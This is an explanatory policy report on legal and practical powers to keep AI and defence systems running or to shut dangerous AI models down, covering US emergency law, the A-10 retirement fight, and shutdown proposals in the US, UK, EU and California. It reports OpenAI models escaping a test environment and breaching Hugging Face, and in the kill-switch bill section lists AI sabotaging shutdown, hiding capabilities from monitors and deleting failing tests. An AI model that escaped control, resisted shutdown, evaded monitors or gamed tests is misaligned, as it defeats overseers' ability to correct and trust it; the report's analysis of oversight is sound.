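The leading American case on these limits is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War and hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to order the seizure.

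Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's authority must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and he found neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. Courts now more often use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes.

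An order to accept a priority contract for an existing AI service would rank near the strong end of Jackson's scale, because Congress passed the Defense Production Act to authorize such orders. An order to retrain a model could be challenged on the ground that Congress never approved it. An announcement that a company must keep its model running would have very little legal support if it cited no law, as with the demands that Trump and Hegseth posted in February 2026.

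A president who wanted to run the model himself would have fewer options. The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A 1948 military draft law, still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant, mine or "other facility" whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. A data centre might count as a facility, but taking the building would do little good without people who knew how to operate the model.

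The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property that it takes, which makes forced operation more expensive but does not prevent it. In 1951 the Supreme Court held that the United States owed the Pewee Coal Company $2,241.26 for losses caused by the government's decisions after it took over the company's mine during the Second World War to avert a strike. A company that wants to leave a business would get more help from a 1920 decision, in which the court held that Louisiana could not make the Brooks-Scanlon Company keep running a small railway at a loss. That decision would be less help to the developer of a dangerous but profitable model, because the developer could not claim to be losing money.

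Customers have less protection than suppliers. In 1923 the court refused to compensate a firm whose contract to buy steel became worthless when the government ordered the mill's whole output for the First World War. If officials moved a developer's servers to defence work, a hospital that used them to sort referrals might have no claim against the developer or the government.

Judges tend to defer to the government on national security, which could matter more for AI than for coal. Two weeks after the Campbell ruling, different judges on the same appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. The cases involved different statutes, and the Anthropic case concerned what the military buys for itself. But in Campbell the court gave great weight to the states' long-standing control over power plants and to the plan Michigan had approved, and an AI developer could rely on neither.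 No state commission reviews the retirement of an AI model, so a judge would have no approved plan to weigh against the president's claim of an emergency.

Expiry dates limit emergency powers less than they appear to. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over the Iran hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents of both parties kept renewing it for more than four decades after the hostages came home. The president can renew an emergency with a signature, but Congress normally needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end one against the president's wishes.

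Speed can matter as much as the final ruling. In the steel case, a lower court issued an injunction within three weeks of the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled after 55 days. Campbell's opponents won after 476 days, and the plant is still under orders to stay available. An AI developer in the steel companies' position might get a ruling soon enough to matter. It would need a judge to suspend the order at the start, and the judge would have to weigh a disputed danger from the model against the government's claim that national defence depended on the model.

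### Who wants to stop the system

Emergency powers could seriously obstruct a developer that wanted to withdraw a model against the president's wishes. An order to keep the model running would take effect before any court had reviewed it. The obstacle would be strongest for a model the developer still sold to others, and weakest for one it had withdrawn completely or would have to retrain. Because the Defense Production Act's penalties are small, a developer that feared a catastrophe might well withdraw the model anyway, although it would risk losing government contracts and facing other retaliation.

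The same powers would not prevent the federal government from stopping a system. Section 202(c) and the Defense Production Act permit officials to issue orders but do not require them to. Wright could let Campbell close by allowing the seventh order to lapse in February 2027. If one department had ordered a model to stay online and another wanted it stopped, the president could withdraw the order.

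A state government, by contrast, can be overruled. Michigan had approved Campbell's closure, but a federal official overrode it eight days before the plant was due to close. Valid federal orders prevail over conflicting state law, so if a state tried to force a dangerous model out of service, a federal order could require the developer to keep it running. The state could sue, as Michigan did, but it might not win until long after the emergency that prompted its own order had passed.

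## Why do defence systems outlast decisions to retire them?

In 2014 the US Air Force asked to retire its fleet of A-10 attack aircraft, and it now plans to fly some of them until 2030. Congress caused most of that delay by writing minimum fleet sizes into law. The military also ran its nuclear command network on floppy disks until 2019, although no known law required it to. A military AI system would probably be more like the network than the A-10, because few local jobs would depend on it, but other systems would rely on it and any replacement would have to pass tests first.

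### Twelve years of trying to retire the A-10

The A-10 entered service in 1977. It flies low and slowly to destroy tanks and protect troops close to the enemy, a job called close air support. In its fiscal 2014 budget, the Air Force assumed that all 283 aircraft would fly until at least 2035. A year later, facing tighter spending limits, it proposed to retire them all by 2019 and save $4.2 billion over five years, according to GAO's *Force Structure* (2016).

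Congress responded in the annual defence authorization act, which sets policy for the Pentagon but does not itself provide money.

| Fiscal year of the act | What the Air Force wanted | What Congress required |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 and 2016 | Retire every A-10 by 2019 | No spending on retirement |
| 2017 | Finish retiring them by 2022 | At least 171 operational aircraft, no staff cuts in A-10 squadrons, and no retirement until the Air Force met certain conditions |
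| 2026 | Retire all 162 that remained within the year | At least 103 aircraft until 30 September 2026 |

Congress had relented somewhat between the last two acts and let the Air Force cut about a quarter of the fleet after 2024. The Air Force then tried to retire the rest three years early, and lawmakers intervened again.

An agency can easily evade a minimum fleet size if it can underfund the aircraft and then declare them worthless. The 2026 provision therefore also barred the Air Force from cutting staff or upkeep "in a manner that presumes future congressional authority to divest such aircraft", as quoted in Flying's *A-10, Other Legacy Aircraft Provided New Lifeline*. The Air Force could still scrap individual aircraft too damaged to be worth repairing.

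The Pentagon had expected to save $423 million by retiring the whole fleet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Defense Bill, Congress Rejects Bid to Retire A-10s, F-15Es* estimates that keeping nearly two-thirds of it would cost roughly $270 million. Lawmakers did not say where that money would come from.

### The arguments over the aircraft

The Air Force argued that the A-10 would not survive modern air defences and that other aircraft could support ground troops. It also needed the A-10's maintenance crews for the new F-35 fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in 2015 Deborah Lee James, then Air Force Secretary, complained that critics ignored the risk that keeping the A-10 posed to other missions, such as winning control of the air.

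The A-10's defenders called it the cheapest and most effective way to support troops, and they had good evidence about its pilots' training. GAO found that a newly qualified A-10 pilot had to fly 22 close air support training flights a year, compared with 12 for an F-35 pilot and as few as 4 for some F-16 pilots. The A-10 was also the only US military aircraft assigned to escort helicopters rescuing aircrew from hostile territory. In 2015 the Air Force studied giving that job to F-16s or F-15Es, and concluded that their crews could not fit in the extra training and that the aircraft would need upgrades.

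GAO objected that nobody could judge the risk of retiring the A-10, because the Air Force had never defined how much close air support or rescue capacity it needed. GAO did not say that the Air Force had to keep the aircraft. The $4.2 billion savings estimate was also unreliable. It left out the cost of using other aircraft more, which would have reduced the savings, and the cost of upgrades the A-10 might need, which would have increased them.

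GAO also asked the Pentagon to set rules on what a service must know before it proposes to retire a major weapon early. The Pentagon said its existing procedures were good enough, and GAO gave up on the recommendation in 2020.

### Was Congress right to wait?

The war with Iran in 2026 gave the A-10's defenders their best argument in years. In 2016, GAO had identified two missions besides close air support that could suffer if the Air Force retired the aircraft. One was rescue, for which the Air Force had not chosen a successor. The other was fighting swarms of small boats, for which the Air Force had rated the A-10 its best single aircraft in its own analysis.

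Ten years later, A-10s did both jobs. They attacked Iranian boats near the Strait of Hormuz, and on 3 April they flew inside Iran during the search for the crew of a downed F-15E, according to *Air Force Extends A-10 Warthog Through 2030 After Combat Missions in Iran* (2026). Rescuers recovered both airmen. Iranian fire badly damaged one A-10, whose pilot reached friendly airspace before ejecting.

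The Air Force had itself come to doubt its original plan to retire the A-10. An internal study in 2016 concluded that the aircraft should stay in service into the 2030s, and a 2019 review called for more fighter squadrons, including A-10 squadrons.

The war shows that the A-10 was useful, but not that keeping it was the best use of the money. With ten years' notice, the Air Force could have upgraded another aircraft and trained its crews for rescue, but it had less reason to do so while the A-10 was still flying. Officials told GAO in 2016 that postponing the retirement had removed some of the urgency to plan new training for other crews. In July 2026 the Air Force still had not said which aircraft would take over close air support and rescue (Scanlon, 2026, *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying*), so the lack of a replacement that had justified the first delay could also justify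 the next.

Congress has a stronger case for delaying a retirement when the replacement is in doubt. It would have been reckless for the Air Force to retire its E-3 radar aircraft while officials might still cancel their replacement, the E-7. The 2026 act forbade the service to let its E-3 fleet fall below 16 until enough E-7s arrive to do the work, or until it submits a plan showing how it would manage without the E-3s. The same act barred the Pentagon from using that year's money to cancel the E-7 prototype contract, according to The Aviationist's *FY2026 NDAA* (2025).

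These arguments apply less well to a system that is dangerous to keep. The Air Force objected to the A-10 mainly because of its cost and vulnerability, so delaying its retirement cost money and put Air Force pilots at some risk. A delay in withdrawing a dangerous AI model could put many other people at risk, however useful the model was.

### Keeping the aircraft but losing the pilots

On 20 April 2026 the Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, postponed the A-10's final retirement from 2029 to 2030. He said this would preserve combat power while manufacturers increased production of new aircraft. Air Force Times (2026) reported that the Air Force expects to keep 54 A-10s until 2029 and 36 until 2030.

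By then the Air Force had already cut much of the support the fleet needed. The last class of new A-10 pilots graduated that month, and the service was ending major overhauls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Delays A-10 Retirement Until 2030*. The 2026 act had protected the number of aircraft and the funding for their units but had not kept the training school open.

In July Representative Abe Hamadeh of Arizona introduced a bill to reverse this. It would require the Air Force to keep at least 126 A-10s through fiscal 2033 and rebuild its training and maintenance for them. The service would also have to keep some retired aircraft in a condition that allows their return to use (D'Urso, 2026, *BRRRRT Act's Text Reveals New Details About Plan to Save the A-10s*). The bill went to two House committees.

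The list of sponsors reflects local interests. It includes members from Georgia and Missouri, which have the last two A-10 bases, and Arizona's Davis-Monthan base had flown the aircraft since 1976. But local jobs cannot explain all of the support, since the bill's co-leader, Don Davis, represents North Carolina, which has no A-10 base.

Local support has not kept A-10s at every base either. Two A-10s made a last flight over Davis-Monthan on 29 July (Rzeczpospolita, *Ustawa jak odgłos działka*, 2026). The last operational A-10 at Nellis in Nevada followed in September (Stassis, *Nellis Air Force Base says goodbye to last A-10 Thunderbolt II*, 2026).

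### The nuclear network that ran on floppy disks

The Strategic Automated Command and Control System carries orders to US nuclear forces. It connects commanders with missile silos, submarines and bombers, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. For decades it stored data on 8-inch floppy disks, which ordinary offices had abandoned by the 1990s.

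The Pentagon promised an upgrade in 2016, and in June 2019 the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage. The computer that had used the disks, a 1970s IBM Series/1, stayed in service while the Air Force looked for a replacement, according to PC Gamer's *The US Air Force has finally stopped using floppy disks*.

Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the network, saw its age as an advantage. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he said, according to The Washington Times (2019). Isolation makes a network much harder to attack remotely, but the Air Force could also isolate a modern computer. His argument is therefore a better reason to keep the network off the internet than to keep a machine from the 1970s.

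A more likely reason for the delay is that the network can never stop, because the president must be able to reach nuclear forces at any moment. A new computer would have to work with every silo and command post before the Air Force could retire the old one. The Air Force could replace the disks without solving that problem because the rest of the system stayed the same.

Other old government computers are harder to study because officials keep the details secret. GAO's *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement. One is a 60-year-old Defense Department system whose name GAO withheld as sensitive. GAO put it on a similar list in 2019, but the department still had no plan to modernize it. The system uses an outdated programming language, but its hardware and software still have technical support, and this may have made replacing it seem less urgent.

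Such delays are common. Of the ten systems on the 2019 list, agencies had finished modernizing only three by February 2025. "We've been kicking this can down the road," GAO's Kevin Walsh said in *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025). The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80% of it on running and maintaining existing systems. A high share is normal for any organisation with many computers, but it leaves little for replacements, which cost most in their first years.

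Putting off replacement also makes it harder. Two of the Treasury's systems on the 2025 list, 59 and 51 years old, are written in COBOL and assembly language, which fewer and fewer programmers know. An agency that waits until those programmers have all retired may have nobody who understands the old program well enough to specify its replacement.

### What kept each system in place

| Cause of delay | A-10 | Old computers |
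|---|---|---|
| Laws against retirement | Minimum fleet sizes and spending bans | None known |
| Local jobs | Bases in several states | Little sign of them |
| Fear of a gap | Rescue, small boats and close air support | Nuclear orders must always get through |
| Links to other systems | A-10s provided 44% of the aircraft support for certifying the Air Force troops who direct air strikes | The nuclear network connects missiles, submarines and bombers |
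| Lost skills | Ending pilot training made the aircraft harder to keep | A shortage of programmers makes the Treasury's systems harder to replace |
| Budgets | The search for savings favoured retirement | Most spending goes to existing systems |

The last two rows show that losing skilled people can have opposite effects. An aircraft soon stops flying without them because it needs trained pilots and mechanics every week, but a computer program can run for years after everyone who understood it has gone. Its owner may notice the loss only when trying to replace the program.

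### Which of these would apply to military AI?

Jobs would probably matter least, because a data centre can switch models and keep its staff. Members of Congress would therefore rarely have local job losses to fight, as they do when a military base closes. Companies that sell the model or build products on it would still have money at stake and could lobby to keep it.

Certification would matter more, since testing the replacements was one reason the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude. The Pentagon could test a spare model before an emergency without taking it away from other work, whereas the Air Force could not prepare F-16 crews for rescue without taking time from their other training. Testing the model should cost far less than keeping a second type of aircraft ready, though the Pentagon would have to repeat the tests whenever the model or the work changed.

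The replacement time would also depend on how the military built the surrounding software. Changing models would be like changing the nuclear network's disks if any approved model could do the work, but more like replacing the IBM computer if programmers had spent years adjusting instructions to one model's behaviour. Military staff change posts often, so the people who made those adjustments might have left.

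Secrecy could make a military AI system harder to stop than the A-10. Congress, auditors and journalists have publicly debated the aircraft for more than a decade, using figures for its costs and missions. Few outsiders would know that a classified AI system existed, let alone that it had gone wrong. The system would also have fewer public defenders, so a commander who wanted to remove it might face less opposition than the Air Force did. But if the commander wanted to keep it, hardly anyone else would be able to object.

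Congress has not set a minimum for any AI system, but it could copy the A-10 provisions. As Flying describes it, the 2026 provision restricts retiring the aircraft, cutting their funding and moving them into a status for surplus equipment. It does not require the Air Force to fly them, so the Air Force could still ground every A-10 over a fault such as a cracked wing. A ban on "retiring" an AI model might likewise leave the Pentagon free to suspend it, but a ban on taking the model out of service would also prevent suspension unless lawmakers added an exception for safety.

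Hamadeh's bill is stricter and would halt the A-10's retirement until a fully certified replacement was operational (D'Urso, 2026, *'BRRRRT Act' Introduced in U.S. Congress*). If Congress applied that condition to a dangerous AI model, the model would have to stay in service until another had passed every test, and a flaw common to several models could keep all the candidates from passing. The E-3 provision would be a better template because the Air Force can also meet it with a plan for doing the work another way.

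The A-10's defenders also want retired aircraft kept recoverable in case of war. Doing the same for a model would be cheap, because the Pentagon would only have to store the weights. But stored aircraft are of little use without pilots, and a stored model would likewise become less useful as its users forgot how to work with it and programmers rewrote the software around it. So a commander who expected to need the model again would still have a reason to resist switching it off.

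## Who could order a dangerous AI system shut down, and what stands in the way?

A developer can lawfully shut down a model it hosts, but no US law is designed to let the government order it to do so. The European Commission has had the power to order a shutdown since 2 August 2026. A bill that would create a similar power in the US was still in committee in Congress in late November, and a similar British proposal never came to a vote in the House of Commons. Cutting off the electricity would probably be too slow under American law, and it might not work.

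### Who can stop a hosted model today

The developer can usually act fastest because it runs the model and needs nobody's permission. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has since required staff to pause an AI agent's activity when an automated monitor raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. This is a sensible default, and it causes OpenAI little disruption when the agent is part of an experiment. It would be much harder to let whoever is on duty decide to pause a model that thousands of customers rely on.

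A developer has no such control over copies it doesn't run, like the version of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. The customer has to shut those down. Customers can also stop using a hosted model on their own. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets a company halt a single AI agent or, in an emergency, everything on its account. A hospital that sorts its referrals with a hosted model could protect itself this way, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

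A cloud company can stop a service that breaks its terms. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business suspended the social network Parler over violent posts. Parler went offline within about a day of the warning and took roughly a month to return, and a federal judge refused to make Amazon restore it. A cloud company could take an AI model offline in the same way if the developer rents the company's servers. But it would be reluctant to do this to one of its largest customers, and some developers run their own data centres.

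Courts can act within days if the government can show that someone is breaking the law. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department take over the servers behind Coreflood, a criminal network of about two million infected computers, and send those computers a command to stop the malicious program. The government alleged fraud and illegal interception. Because danger alone is not a legal claim, it would have a weaker case against a model that experts considered dangerous but had not yet harmed anyone.

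The federal government removed Claude twice in 2026, relying on its own role as a customer and on export controls. Congress had not agreed on anything more specific, so AI was subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July.

### A ladder of responses

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what American officials could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. The white paper, which Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published in October, puts the options in order, with cutting the power last because it is the least precise and most costly.

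| Response | Who acts | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a complete list of its accounts |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers that the developer does not control |
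| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling or unreachable, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points and data-centre operators | Many private companies must all act, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system can use computers abroad |

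Responsibility for shutting down an AI system can be divided among several companies, even in an ordinary business arrangement. In the white paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the machines that run it, so the developer cannot step in if the firm fails to shut the system down. The data centre's operator can, but it may know little about what its tenant is running.

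Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system. In a national catastrophe, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, whereas they would be more likely to obey the law, and lose time doing so, if the danger were serious but limited. For such cases, the white paper concludes that going through the courts is the realistic way to stop a system whose owner refuses to act.

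### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently stop an AI system quickly and legally by cutting its electricity. They identify five problems, including the difficulty of finding the right building, uncertainty about legal authority and on-site backup power. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the buildings that could host a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the ones where developers train new models.

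The federal powers that look most relevant have other purposes. Section 202(c), which the Energy Department used to keep the Campbell coal plant open, lets officials order the generation and delivery of electricity during an emergency. It would be hard to read it as a power to deny electricity to one customer. The separate power over grid security emergencies covers malicious electronic acts only if they threaten the grid, so it would not cover an AI system that was attacking hospitals. The president must also declare the emergency before officials can use that power.

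Officials would have similar trouble cutting a data centre's network connection. A wartime provision of the Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming that a war or threat of war exists. No president has used it against a data centre, and a court might not accept that a malfunctioning AI system amounts to a threat of war.

States have more control over local electricity service, but their rules mostly concern unpaid bills and unsafe equipment. A utility that disconnected a data centre at an official's request could face a large claim for damages if the official had no authority. Its lawyers would probably want a written order that cited a law, and nobody has prepared such an order.

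Even a lawful order to cut a data centre's grid power might not stop its computers, because data centres have batteries and generators for power failures. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this equipment kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also need the operator to turn off its generators, but an operator willing to do that could turn off the servers without the utility's help. If the operator refused, the servers could keep running until the generators ran out of fuel, unless police or a court intervened.

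If the hospital kept its patient records in the same data centre as someone else's AI system, cutting the power to shut that system down could harm the hospital more than losing its referral model would.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a specific shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although the draft on Lieu's website dates from 13 July.

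The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

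The secretary could issue an emergency order after finding that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
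- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it might restrict a few accounts instead of shutting the system down. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and notify users where it could.

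A company that disagreed would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The higher penalty would ruin the smallest companies covered, which might earn about $1.4 million a day from their models. But a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay while it fought the order. The government could ask a court to force compliance, but that would take time. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that the scheme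 would still depend on private companies' cooperation, since they would operate the switch.

The power would also come too late for some dangers. Suppose a developer learned that its model would help attackers break into hospital networks but did not want to lose the revenue from it. Until someone used the model to cause enough deaths or damage, the secretary would probably have no incident to base an order on.

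The breach that drew attention to the bill might not have qualified either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) noted that the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer a test, but it would have more trouble arguing that OpenAI was offering an unreleased model to customers.

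The bill has no exemption for military copies of AI systems, so a developer might have to keep an off switch to satisfy Homeland Security while the Pentagon, relying on September's appeals court ruling, treated the same switch as a supply-chain risk.

### The bill's prospects

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the new members arrive in January. House Democrats, who will control the chamber next year, later elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November, Broadband Breakfast reported.

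The Republican leadership has been less receptive. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules, and that President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a Democratic House could pass Lieu's bill next year and still be unable to make it law.

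Senators have been negotiating a different measure. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft under discussion in September that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text. Blocking a release is easier than shutting down a deployed system because no hospital or bank depends on the model yet, but the power would be of little use if the danger became apparent a year after launch.

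*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, names ARI among the bill's supporters. ARI also wants the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it evidently sees no contradiction between protecting AI from attack and letting the government shut it down. Congress could make clear that the two policies are compatible by writing both into the same law.

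### Britain's "last-resort" clause

British MPs proposed a shutdown power before the Hugging Face breach. Computer Weekly reported that Labour MP Alex Sobel drafted it as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, sponsored the amendment.

Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed a clause under which regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that the compromise had created a catastrophic risk. The clause defines that risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential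 services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The clause would let a minister act before the worst harm had happened, even if the AI system was still following its users' instructions. It would also require data-centre operators to install the necessary equipment and keep a secure line to the government, which would address part of the practical problem that Colgan and colleagues found in the United States. However, it would do little about a model that British hospitals used but that ran on servers in another country.

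The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If an operator broke the rules and the government closed its premises or turned off its systems, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the measures and order compensation. A company that obeyed an order at once could not use this route under the clause and would have to rely on ordinary judicial review. The clause also does not mention compensation for customers, so the hospital would probably bear its own costs.

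The Commons debated the bill on 16 June. MPs did not vote on Sobel's amendment and rejected the three they did vote on, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then passed to the House of Lords without his clause.

In that debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, cited the US export-control order of four days earlier as a reason to take Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers seriously (Westminster Brief transcript, 2026). When another government orders a shutdown, a dependent country has to deal with the disruption from a decision it did not make.

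In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones again proposed a shutdown power, calling it a "vital safety net", as Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government instead tabled an amendment on 19 October intended to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad powers to inspect AI companies and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. She objects that the government introduced the clause too late for Parliament to have much chance to examine it. Inspections could reveal a danger earlier, but officials would still need separate authority to shut down a model.

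### The European power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. It can also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns about harm across the EU. A provider that fails to comply with a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in turnover, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of fines at the highest American rate.

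The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing further supply, and recall as taking the system out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. The difference is small for a hosted model, because the developer supplies every answer from its own servers. It matters more when customers hold copies, since a withdrawal would leave those copies running.

The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and can accept binding commitments instead of ordering a recall. This process suits a dispute over inadequate safeguards better than an emergency unfolding over hours. The Commission is not known to have recalled a model, so nobody knows how quickly it could act.

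### Who has to think about the hospital?

California's legislature addressed the disruption a shutdown could cause more directly than most later lawmakers have. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every modified version the developer controlled. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer would have had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

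The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, because a smaller model in a critical setting could do as much harm. The transparency law that California adopted in 2025 has no shutdown requirement.

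| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | How it treats disruption to essential services |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | A court, at the attorney general's request | The developer must take it into account when shutting down |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | The secretary must consider it when writing the rules, but has no express duty to do so when issuing an order |
| Sobel's amendment | A British minister | Disruption caused by AI is a reason to order a shutdown; the minister has no express duty to weigh disruption caused by the shutdown |
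| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No specific duty, but EU measures must be proportionate |

SB 1047 would have made a company consider what a shutdown would disrupt at the right moment, but the company might not have known which hospitals relied on its model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a federal department with better access to other agencies would consider disruption, but perhaps years before the emergency. Any order the secretary issued would have to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but this requirement doesn't mention what users might lose.

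Under the American bill, the secretary would have to consider, when writing the rules, requiring companies to be able to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. With such a requirement, the developer could restore a basic referral service for the hospital soon after a shutdown, provided the earlier version did not have the same flaw.

Congress could add a requirement that the secretary weigh disruption before ordering a shutdown. A developer might then challenge an order much as MetLife challenged its designation, by arguing that the secretary had not considered all the consequences, such as the effect on some of the developer's users. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring the secretary to consider only the information available at the time and to publish a fuller assessment afterwards.

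### Could a government misuse the power?

Officials with the power to shut down AI systems could also use it to punish the companies that make them. The two courts in the Claude dispute disagreed about whether officials had been punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. A president who wanted to hurt a developer could do far more damage by switching off its main product for every customer than by cancelling a government contract.

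The AI Kill Switch Act gives less protection against a hostile secretary than its list of incidents suggests. Three of the four triggers require no minimum harm, and the one for loss of control is especially broad. A coding assistant that deleted a failing test to make a program appear to work might count as pursuing a goal its developer had not intended. Such behaviour is common enough that the secretary could probably find a qualifying incident in most widely used models. The company's best argument would be that a total shutdown was out of proportion to a minor fault.

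The developer would have to make that argument first to the secretary who issued the order, and then to a court while its model stayed offline. A ruling could take more than a year, as it did in the Campbell case, and by then most of the developer's customers would have moved to a competitor.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that requiring a kill switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. This could happen if, for example, someone used the switch to knock out an essential service, as Hendrycks and colleagues warned. That risk is a good reason to protect the switch with several independent approvals, but a weaker reason to have no switch, because developers that host their own models can already turn them off.

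Supporters argue that Congress should decide who can order a shutdown before a crisis occurs. Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes one who points out that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that escapes human control. Events in 2026 also suggest that a government without a suitable law will improvise, as Trump did with a social media post and the Commerce Department with an export-control letter. Lieu's bill would at least require officials to identify an incident, choose a proportionate response, report to Congress and defend the order in court.

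Senators had a similar argument in 2010, when Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed emergency powers over privately owned networks. Critics called the proposal an internet kill switch. The sponsors replied that the wartime provision in the Communications Act already gave the president broader and vaguer power than their bill would. Congress never passed the bill, and the wartime provision is still in force.

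The sponsors' reply is only partly convincing, for the internet or for AI, because adding a new power with safeguards does not remove existing powers. If Lieu's bill became law, an official who disliked its conditions could still send another export-control letter. Congress could prevent this by making the new procedure the only way to order a domestic AI service offline for safety reasons. It could also make each order expire automatically after perhaps two weeks unless a judge extended it. The current bill contains neither the exclusivity rule nor the time limit.

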